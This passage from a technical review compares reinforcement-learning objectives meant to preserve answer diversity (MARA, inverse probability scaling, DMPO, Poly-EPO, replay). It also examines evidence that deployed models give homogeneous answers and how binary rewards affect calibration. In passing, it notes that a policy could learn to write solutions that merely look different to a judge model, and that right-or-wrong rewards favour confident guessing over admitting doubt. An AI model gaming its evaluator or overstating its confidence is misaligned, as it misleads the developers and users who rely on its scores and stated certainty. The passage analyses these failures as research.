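4. It leaves the other rewards alone and makes the usual update, including the KL penalty.

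In the 9:1 example, substitution is the anchor and still receives a reward of 1, while integration by parts receives 1.022. The best policy under these rewards uses the two methods equally often.

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\ln[p(y)/p^{\text{ref}}(y)]$ from the reward for an answer $y$. For good answers, MARA's reward cancels the reference probability in this penalty and leaves a constant minus $\beta\ln p(y)$, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The other answers get an ordinary KL penalty. MARA therefore avoids the main danger of an entropy bonus, which is that thousands of wrong answers can together receive a lot of probability. But it still counts every wording as a separate answer. If substitution has ten times as many acceptable wordings as integration by parts, an even spread over wordings gives a 10:1 split between the methods.

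In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the required format. The results on open-ended questions are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on user conversations, then scored its answers to creative questions with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

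| | Reward in training | Reward from a second model | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.25 for the last column and 0.1 for the one before it. Only the forward-KL version's lead in distinct answers is large compared with these errors. On a measure of diversity in meaning, all the trained models scored below the base model, and MARA did no better than GRPO.

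They also applied MARA to models that propose drug molecules. In one task it found 6,834 unique molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But it scored 59 against 67 on a count of structurally dissimilar groups, with standard deviations of 8 and 3. Finding more molecules without finding more kinds is what one would expect from a method that treats every distinct output as a separate answer.

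### Dividing the reward by an answer's own probability

In the simplified gradient model, a common answer gains on an equally good rare one because the policy samples it more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, cancel this advantage by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. The logits then change at the rate

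$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

In the integral example, substitution has a probability of 0.3, integration by parts 0.1 and the wrong answer 0.6. Their rates of change are 0.4, 0.8 and −1.2, respectively, so the rarer correct method now gains probability faster. The probabilities stop changing when each is proportional to its answer's reward, which here means an even split between the two correct methods.

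Inverse probability scaling treats the $p$ in $r/p$ as a fixed number when computing the update. Otherwise, training would have nothing to maximise, because the expected value of $r/p$ equals the sum of the rewards for every policy that can give every answer. The resulting update follows the gradient of $\sum_i r_i\ln p_i$, which is highest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. This makes the method a persistent diversity objective if it stays in place until training ends.

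Sinha and colleagues' theorem on collapse covers only expected reward with no added terms, although they describe the collapse as unavoidable whatever regularisation a developer adds. An entropy bonus pushes the policy towards an even split, and whether this prevents collapse depends on the strength of the push.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the group. Suppose four of eight rollouts solve the integral by substitution, one solves it by parts and three are wrong. The scaled rewards are 2 for each substitution rollout, 8 for the parts rollout and 0 for each wrong answer, with a mean of 2. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are 0 for each substitution rollout, 2.45 for the parts rollout and −0.82 for each wrong answer. The update doesn't reinforce substitution further because it already makes up half the group.

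This example assumes that a program can tell the two solution methods apart. If it only compares final answers, all five correct rollouts get the same scaling factor. GRPO's normalisation then removes that factor, so the update is the same as in plain GRPO. Like the batch penalty, this scaling cannot bring back an answer that no longer appears in the group.

For each objective, the table gives the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers under the best policy, when the reference model prefers one of them 9:1.

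| Objective | Both earn 1 | Common answer earns 1, rare one 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 9:1 | about 200,000:1 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.01 | 1:1 | about 22,000:1 |
| MARA with a threshold of 0.9 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1:1 | 10:9 |

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on a grid with several equally good regions, where an agent walks to a square and collects the reward there. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, while IPS-GRPO found all of them. IPS-GRPO's distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report less collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks, with performance at least as good as the baseline's.

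### Matching a target within the group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a second loss to GRPO that compares the policy with a target distribution over the sampled group. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives each rollout a target share proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, so equally rewarded rollouts get equal shares. It then computes the policy's own share for each rollout, using the average log-probability per token $\phi_i$ so that long answers are not at a disadvantage:

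$$q_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

The extra loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

DMPO is motivated by the claim that GRPO implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to a target concentrated on the single best answer, and that forward KL would cover more answers. But when many answers earn full reward, there is no single best one, so the target spreads evenly over all of them. The analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than the shape of the target. DMPO may still help, because its target gives equally good rollouts equal probability.

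Averaging over tokens makes this a weak form of balance. If two correct 1,000-token solutions have average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.35 per token, DMPO's formula gives them nearly equal shares, in a ratio of 1.05 to 1. But the policy is $e^{50}$ times as likely to generate the first solution as the second. The loss can therefore be close to zero even when the policy overwhelmingly favors one solution.

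The main experiments use optimization problems with many valid solutions, such as planning a route, and score each solution by how close it comes to a near-optimal one. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems in images, compared with 38.4%. These gains are consistent with the model searching more widely, but the scores measure solution quality, not how many kinds of solution the finished model produces.

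### Scoring a set of answers together

The objectives so far score each answer separately. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score whole sets:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(y_i)\right)\times d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Here $d$ measures how many different strategies the set contains. Because the two factors multiply, a set of varied but wrong answers scores zero. The objective also has no bonus weight to tune or anneal, which Orney and colleagues consider an advantage over adding a bonus to the reward.

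The program forms many smaller sets from one group of rollouts, scores each set, and subtracts the average score. Each rollout's advantage is the average of these results over the sets that contain it. A second language model sorts the rollouts by strategy.

In a hypothetical group of four rollouts, two use substitution correctly, one uses parts correctly and one fails with a third strategy. The program scores pairs, and $d$ is the number of distinct strategies in a pair divided by two. The pair of substitutions scores 0.5 because both are correct but use the same strategy. A substitution paired with parts scores 1, and any pair that includes the failure scores 0.5. The resulting advantages are zero for each substitution, +0.17 for parts and −0.17 for the failure.

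Orney and colleagues report pass@k gains of up to 20% on mathematics test sets and more variety in the model's answers. Accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most common answer as the final one, also improved more as the number of samples grew. This makes it less likely that the added variety is only extra wrong guesses.

### Counting methods, wordings and mistakes

An objective needs a measure of variety, and the easiest measures to compute mix very different things together. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete answers into its parts. In the simple case where every correct final answer rests on valid reasoning, the total is

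$$H(Y) = h(p_+) + (1-p_+)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong}) + p_+\left[H(Z) + H(Y\mid Z)\right].$$

The success rate is $p_+$, and $h(p_+)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be right. The next term measures the variety of wrong answers. In the brackets, $H(Z)$ is the variety of methods among correct answers, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the variety of wordings within a method. Yu and colleagues also separate out solutions that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning, since these are not real alternatives.

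For the integral, the choice between substitution and parts contributes about 0.22 to an entropy of 0.90. If every solution also has 1,000 equally likely wordings, the total rises to 7.8 and the choice of method accounts for only 3% of it. Moving from a 3:1 split to an even split would add 0.05, while doubling the number of wordings would add 0.69. A bonus on the entropy of whole answers therefore mainly rewards rewording, as a bonus on token entropy does.

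The quantity of interest is the effective number of correct modes,

$$N = e^{H(Z)},$$

where $H(Z)$ covers only answers that are correct and validly reasoned. Two equally common methods give 2, a 3:1 split gives 1.75 and a 9:1 split gives 1.38. Rewording has no effect on this number. Neither does replacing wrong answers with correct ones, as long as the proportions among the methods stay the same.

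Token entropy, which developers usually log, is a poor measure of variety. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six different RLVR methods. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right answers to the same questions, and the difference was clear in 10. High entropy can thus reflect uncertainty in failed attempts. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet its two models kept 84% and 86% of the base model's effective number of modes. At the 3-billion scale, Clip-Cov ended with lower entropy than KL-Cov but kept slightly more modes, 96.0% against 94.8%.

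Models that kept more modes also tended to have a higher pass@64 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each size had only five or six models, each trained once, so this is weak evidence that modes matter for repeated sampling. The number of modes kept was less closely linked to single-answer accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO kept slightly fewer modes than GRPO (88.8% against 89.6%) but solved 77.2% of the MATH-500 problems with its most likely answer, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

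A faulty measure of diversity does more damage in a persistent objective than in a transient bonus. A transient bonus that rewards new wordings wastes some of the search, and some odd wording may remain afterwards, but nothing continues to reward it. In a persistent objective, the same mistake is part of the definition of the best policy, so further training brings the model closer to behaviour the developer did not want. In Poly-EPO, a judge model's output affects the reward throughout training, so the policy could learn to write solutions that merely look different to the judge. Yu and colleagues used a judge only to assess finished answers, and people checked its classifications.

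### Staying close to the base model or replaying what training found

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* uses tasks in which a program can identify a solution's mode, so no judge is needed. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits, and each feasible set of ingredients is a mode. In MathIR, the model chooses a sequence of algebraic operations that isolates $x$, and each resulting sequence of equations is a mode.

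The benchmark measures variety as the probability that two correct answers use different modes:

$$D = 1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use mode $c$. An even split over two modes gives 0.5, and a 9:1 split gives 0.18. The related figure $1/(1-D)$ is another effective number of modes, which gives less weight to rare modes than the entropy version. It equals 2 for the even split and 1.22 for the 9:1 split. Like the entropy version, it does not depend on how often the model is right.

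The paper compares a KL penalty with replay, a method for keeping solutions that training has already found. The first time a correct mode appears for a training prompt, the program stores that answer, up to a limit of 16 modes per prompt. At each update it chooses one prompt's store and also trains the model to reproduce everything in it, with the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{\ln\pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

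where $e_c$ is the stored answer for mode $c$, $|e_c|$ its length in tokens and $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number stored. Each mode counts equally, however often the model finds it. Apart from the division by length, this pulls the policy the same way as inverse probability scaling, but it also works for modes missing from the current group. The weight on the loss is constant, so replay counts as a persistent objective.

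When the researchers weighted stored modes by how often new rollouts produced them, instead of equally, a half-billion-parameter model found about 0.32 fewer extra modes per prompt in eight attempts. The difference in pass@8 was too small to detect.

They then trained the same model with a KL penalty at six weights from 0.001 to 0.3. The table compares the strongest penalty with replay. Both use Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

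| Task and method | Pass@8 | Probability that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

The formula for the best policy helps explain the reversal. The penalty preserves the base model's proportions, and on PantryPlan the base model was already very varied, with a score of 0.91. But a strong penalty also limits how far accuracy can rise above the base model's. At $\beta = 0.3$, the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of at most $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. If the base model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the best policy solves it in 76%. If the base model solves it once in a thousand attempts, the best policy reaches only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.2. A weaker penalty would raise this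 limit but do less to resist narrowing during training.

The PantryPlan result is less impressive than it looks because the task has so few possible answers. Each answer is a string of six binary digits, one for each ingredient, so only 64 answers are possible, and on average about 18 of them are feasible. A model that guessed at random would be right more than a quarter of the time, would usually succeed within eight attempts and would score about 0.94 for variety. The base model's variety may therefore come from random guessing as much as from a range of useful solutions, and a KL penalty preserves it in either case.

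On MathIR, both methods produced about one mode per problem. Replay's advantage there was in correctness. Replay can store only the modes that the model finds during training.

Replay did better on average than two methods that reward variety within the current group. Over five tasks, replay combined with MaxRL, an objective that gives extra weight to rare successes, raised the variety score by 0.320 compared with Dr. GRPO. GAPO, which weights correct rollouts by how common their mode is in the group, raised it by 0.225, and SetPO, which rewards differences in meaning, raised it by 0.066. GAPO did best of the three on PantryPlan. The researchers did not tune the competing methods for these tasks, and tuning them could change the ranking.

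### The cost to someone who asks once

A policy can use a variety of methods without losing accuracy if every method always works. It loses accuracy when it gives probability to answers that fail or are only partly right, and the objectives differ in how much probability they allow such answers.

Inverse probability scaling avoids this drawback when wrong answers earn exactly zero, but partial credit can make it severe. If one answer earns 1 and a hundred flawed answers earn 0.1 each, the reward-proportional policy gives the best answer only 9% of the time. MARA treats all answers above its threshold as equally good, so the threshold determines how much quality the developer gives up. In the task with two numbers, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness. On the creative questions, its training reward was slightly below RLOO's, but the second reward model scored MARA higher. None of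 the MARA experiments used questions with one correct final answer.

The share of DMPO's target that goes to wrong rollouts depends on $\alpha$. In a group with two correct and six wrong rollouts, the wrong ones together get 52% at $\alpha = 1$ and almost nothing at $\alpha = 0.1$. GRPO's own reward counteracts this by favoring correct rollouts, and the reported average on mathematics rose by 2.0%, so the experiments show no loss.

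For Poly-EPO, the product of accuracy and diversity can favour deliberate failures. Suppose only one strategy works, the model can also try one that always fails, and $d$ is the share of distinct strategies in a set of three. If the model uses the failing strategy with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$\frac{(1-q)(1+2q-q^2)}{3}$$

which is highest at $q = 0.18$. The best policy would be wrong in 18% of attempts. A different diversity measure would change the figure, and the possibility of rewarding failures is intentional, because Orney and colleagues want the model to keep developing promising strategies that have not yet succeeded. Their headline gains are in pass@k and majority voting, which can improve even if single attempts get worse. A developer who wanted this effect only during training could withdraw the set objective before the end, much as Walder and Karkhanis did by lowering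 k to 1.

The most direct evidence on single attempts is for replay. Adding it to Dr. GRPO raised the average accuracy of sampled answers on all six standard mathematics benchmarks tested, for example from 47.0% to 53.7% on MATH-500 and from 26.1% to 33.9% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Replay hardly changed accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. The gain on these benchmarks cannot come from balancing several methods, because the checker assessed only final answers and the replay store held one solution per problem.

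## Whether homogeneous outputs show which incentive was used

Someone outside the company that trained a model usually has only the finished model to examine. If it keeps giving similar answers, it is tempting to reason backwards to its training:

1. Deployed models give similar answers to open-ended questions.
2. Reinforcement learning made the answers similar.
3. Therefore the developers used no incentive for variety, or removed it before training ended.

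Homogeneity can mean that one model repeats itself or that different models give the same answers. Suppose two models write metaphors about time. If one always compares time to a river and the other always compares it to a thief, each model repeats itself, but their answers never match. If both choose the river half the time and the thief half the time, any two answers have a 50% chance of matching, whether they come from the same model or different ones. An incentive for variety directly affects how much a model repeats itself, but only indirectly affects whether its answers match those of other models.

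### How similar the answers are

The main evidence that deployed models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They filtered a public collection of chatbot conversations to obtain about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a short story. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0.

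Jiang and colleagues turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, though both come from the same company. For the prompt asking for a metaphor about time, the researchers describe two clusters of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

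Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and a rough length, so their similarity scores are well above those of unrelated texts even when their ideas differ. In September 2026, critics measured this effect by re-examining the results with responses from 43 of the original models. When a language model sorted the answers by main idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. When a clustering algorithm sorted them, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some repetition therefore remains after allowing for the shared prompt, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

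The critics also recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 original responses and in 80.5% of 750 new responses from 15 mostly newer models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original responses, which also included many other rare comparisons, so the description of two clusters is wrong. The river comparison does dominate, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried.

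Neither group has a usable sample of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that usually does so may be faithfully reproducing human habits. The critics collected a few human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether models are more homogeneous than people. Jiang and colleagues shared data for the re-examination but do not appear to have published a reply.

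Rewording the prompt also changes the measurements. When the critics told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings cover rose from 44 to 120. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. A model's default answers therefore show its tendencies and may understate what it can do, as Zhou and Li found when they supplied openings that a trained model no longer chose.

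### Where in training the variety disappears

Jiang and colleagues write that they have not established what causes the similarity between models' outputs. Their study compares finished models, many of which, such as GPT-4o, are general chat models not trained mainly by RLVR. Testing whether reinforcement learning is responsible requires measuring the same model before and after that training.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made such measurements on Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. The Think and Instruct models started from the same base model and went through three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model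 on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other; and a version of GRPO with verifiable rewards.

The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and began reinforcement learning from the base model. The table shows how each stage changed the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt.

| Change, in points of the base model's diversity | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
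|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On these averages, most of the diversity loss happened during supervised fine-tuning and little during reinforcement learning. The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the already narrow Think checkpoint and was trained on answers from a wider range of sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

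Reinforcement learning reduced diversity much more on some tasks than it did on average. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. A stage's effect also depends on how much diversity remains after earlier stages. Think, for example, had little left to lose when reinforcement learning began. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled only 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, and removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so they would have missed most changes in rare solutions or in methods that appear only in the reasoning.

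Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly to the loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained with reinforcement learning, so a student that imitates them could inherit any narrowing it caused. The student's homogeneity might then reflect the incentives used to train those models.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained. They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, especially on hard tasks, but diversity did not return, so the written reasoning had not made the final answers similar.

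In measurements of an earlier model family, reinforcement learning plays a somewhat larger role in reducing diversity. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts from every stage of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. On their measure, diversity fell at each of the three stages, including RLVR.

Their score depends on how well a separate base model can predict one answer after reading the others:

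$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-h}$$

Here $a_n$ is the number of bits per byte needed to predict the last answer when the other answers are known, and $h$ is the average number needed to predict each answer on its own. If the answers are repetitive, the others make the last one easier to predict, so $a_n$ is small. The factor $C$ stops random text from getting a high score.

The score can also fall without any increase in repetition. If the answers share nothing, $a_n$ equals $h$ and the score is $h\,2^{-h}$. If a change in style made each answer more predictable and lowered $h$ from 1.2 to 0.8, the score would fall from 0.52 to 0.46. Some of the decline that Khoriaty and colleagues found could therefore come from more predictable writing.

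### Whether training on mathematics narrows creative writing

The inference also holds only if reinforcement learning on checkable problems affects open-ended answers. Song and colleagues found that the loss of diversity spreads from solved to unsolved mathematics questions, but stories and mottos are much less like the solved questions.

The RL-Zero models offer the closest test, because reinforcement learning was their only post-training. On a set of creative-writing prompts, they kept about 100% of the base model's diversity, while Think and Instruct lost more than 60% of theirs. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think's and Instruct's stories, so reinforcement learning seems to have left the RL-Zero models' writing mostly unchanged.

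However, the six RL-Zero models were trained with different kinds of reward: some for mathematics, some for code, one for following instructions and one for a general mixture. The 100% figure combines all six, so it is only indirect evidence about training on mathematics. It is still evidence that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards doesn't always make a model's stories alike. A developer could omit every variety incentive from such training and still release a model that writes varied stories.

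### Preference data, self-distillation and shared sources

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper from Stanford and Northeastern, argues that preference training can make answers more alike if the people who rate them favour familiar text, and proposes a prompting method as a remedy. According to a summary in the newsletter article *The Artificial Hivemind*, raters systematically prefer fluent and predictable answers, and this biases the preference data even if the reward model and the optimization are perfect.

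The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose that raters add to an answer's quality $r_i$ a bonus of $\alpha\ln p_i^{\text{ref}}$, so that text the reference model finds likely scores higher. The best policy is then

$$p_i \propto \left(p_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

The bias turns a 9:1 ratio between two equally good answers into 81:1 if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and 729:1 if $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 9:1. The KL penalty here stays in the objective until the end of training, so it is a persistent diversity objective by the earlier test. The best policy is still more repetitive than the reference.

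Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models and judge models, whose scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. They compared the scores with the average ratings that 25 people gave to each of several hundred answers. Training on such scores may push the model being trained towards one of several answers that people consider equally good.

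The 23-point loss in Instruct's DPO stage is consistent with the idea that preference data narrow a model, but it does not test the claim about human taste, because some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgments. If those judgments favour typical text, the GPT model may have picked up the bias from human raters or in some other way.

Self-distillation can also narrow a model. One version samples a correct answer from the model and shows it to a copy of the same model, which acts as teacher. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that the best policy under this objective can be less varied than the base model. If $k$ is the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities in the base model, the ratio under the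 best policy is

$$k\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[i_1 - i_2\right]\right)$$

where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the amounts by which seeing the demonstration raises the log-probability of each answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty towards the base model.

In the integral example, the base model uses substitution three times as often as integration by parts, so three quarters of the correct demonstrations show substitution. Suppose seeing a method makes it four times as likely relative to the other. The average of $i_1-i_2$ is then $(0.75-0.25)\ln 4$, or $\ln 2$. Without a KL penalty, the best policy uses substitution six times as often as parts. With $\beta=1$, the ratio is about 4.2. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would leave the best ratio at 3.

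Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs. Each graph had several routes to a target, and each route passed through words of one category, such as birds or fruits, so they could count how many categories a model's 64 attempts covered. Self-distillation gave good pass@1 but covered the fewest categories. GRPO covered somewhat more, and GRPO with a reward for using different categories within the group covered considerably more. On harder graphs, where the researchers had cut some of the routes, the self-distilled model solved none. On science questions, self-distillation similarly gave higher pass@1 but improved little with further attempts.

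None of these causes fully explains why models from different companies give the same answer. If training narrowed each model onto an arbitrary answer, one might settle on the river and another on the thief. Their agreement suggests that the models already shared a preference, which narrowing then strengthened. That preference could come from human writing that all developers use, from synthetic text that one model generated and others trained on, or from similar preference data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and synthetic data as possible causes but do not test them. Because RLVR tends to favour whichever good answer starts out more common, models from different companies could converge on the same answer even if they were trained with different incentives.

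### One set of outputs, several training histories

Even if reinforcement learning did make a model's answers similar, that similarity would not show which incentive was used in training. Suppose a deployed model solves the integral by substitution about 95% of the time and by parts about 4% or 5% of the time. Under the models used in earlier sections, at least five training histories could produce this split.

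| History | Substitution / parts / wrong at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone, starting from 30/10/60 | 95 / 4 / 1 |
| A bonus brings the policy to 25/15/60, then the developer removes it and trains to 99.9% success | 95.5 / 4.4 / 0.1 |
| A KL penalty with β = 0.1 stays to the end, with a reference model at 57/3/40 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| A minimum entropy of about 0.2 stays to the end | up to 95 / 5 / 0 |
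| A retained term leaves the choice at 82/18, and the deployed model samples at temperature 0.5 | 95 / 5 / 0 |

The developer used no incentive in the first row, a transient one in the second, and persistent objectives in the other three. A hundred answers are too few to reliably distinguish a 4% error rate from a 5% one. More samples might reveal the differences in error rate, but those differences also depend on how long training lasted and how hard the question was.

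A persistent objective may also reward a kind of variety that the observer does not measure. On the creative-writing prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A token-entropy bonus kept throughout training could be consistent with this pattern, since new wording also earns the bonus. In that case, an observer who compared only meanings would find the outputs homogeneous and might wrongly conclude that there had been no bonus.

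The objective may also apply only to some prompts. Song and colleagues' batch penalty had no measurable effect on variety for questions the model had already solved. A developer could keep such a penalty until the end of mathematics training without affecting how the model writes about time.

Varied outputs do not show that a model was trained with a persistent diversity objective either. The variety may come from a broad base model, a wide range of fine-tuning examples or an exploration bonus that left an even split behind. When developers publish their training recipes, these are therefore better evidence about the incentive than samples from the model.

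### The comparison that would separate the histories

A direct test would train the same base model in three ways, with the same questions, task reward and number of updates. One run would have no variety term, one would keep it to the end, and one would remove it halfway. Each version would need several runs, because the answer a policy settles on can depend on chance. Researchers would sample all the models at the same temperature, halfway through training and at the end, and count the distinct ideas or methods among good answers. The prompts should include both open-ended ones and the kind used in training.

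If the run with the removed term became as repetitive as the run that never had one, while the run that kept it stayed varied, outputs could help identify a retained term. They could not distinguish a removed term from one that never existed. If the run with the removed term stayed as varied as the run that kept it, variety in a finished model would not show that the incentive was persistent. If its variety fell between that of the other two runs, the result would probably depend on how long training continued after the removal, so the researchers would need to test more than one stopping point.

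Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. On the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone and with an added diversity reward, and the reward clearly increased the number of categories used. Walder and Karkhanis withdrew a pass@8 reward partway through training, but they measured successes rather than distinct methods. The two results can't be combined into a full comparison because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

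Even a full comparison would support only a probabilistic judgment about a model whose training history is unknown. Suppose 90% of models trained without a retained variety term were homogeneous, compared with 70% of those trained with one. Finding that a particular model was homogeneous would then multiply the odds that it was trained without one by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Homogeneity would be strong evidence that no term was retained only if models trained with one were rarely homogeneous across the base models, fine-tuning data and sampling settings that developers use.

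## Overconfidence, and whether variety repairs it

Researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, and more variety does not affect them all in the same way. An incentive for variety may therefore make a model look less certain, because it repeats the same answer less often, without correcting its overconfidence.

### Three meanings of confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three measures of confidence. Token-based confidence is the probability the model assigns to the text it writes. Consistency-based confidence is the share of repeated attempts that reach the same final answer. Verbalized confidence is a number the model states, such as "95% sure".

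A model's agreement across attempts, its stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its final answer can differ widely for one question. Suppose a model reasons its way to 12 in half of its attempts and to 15 in the other half, and always says it is 95% sure. Agreement is only 50%. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has already determined the number, so that number gets a probability close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that such final-answer probabilities were far too high for this reason.

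### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer but is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.29.

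The Brier score is the average of $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example it is

$$0.7\times(0.99-1)^2 + 0.3\times(0.99-0)^2 \approx 0.294.$$

If the model claimed 70% instead, the score would be 0.21. No other fixed number does better.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

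| Confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time overall | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every answer | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the half that are right 90% of the time, 50% on the half that are right 50% of the time | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |

### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not encourage doubt

In ordinary RLVR, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model calls it certain or a guess. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than not answering. If one of eight rollouts guesses correctly and the other seven decline to answer, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

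The results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* fit this account. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, equal to its error rate. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same scores. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

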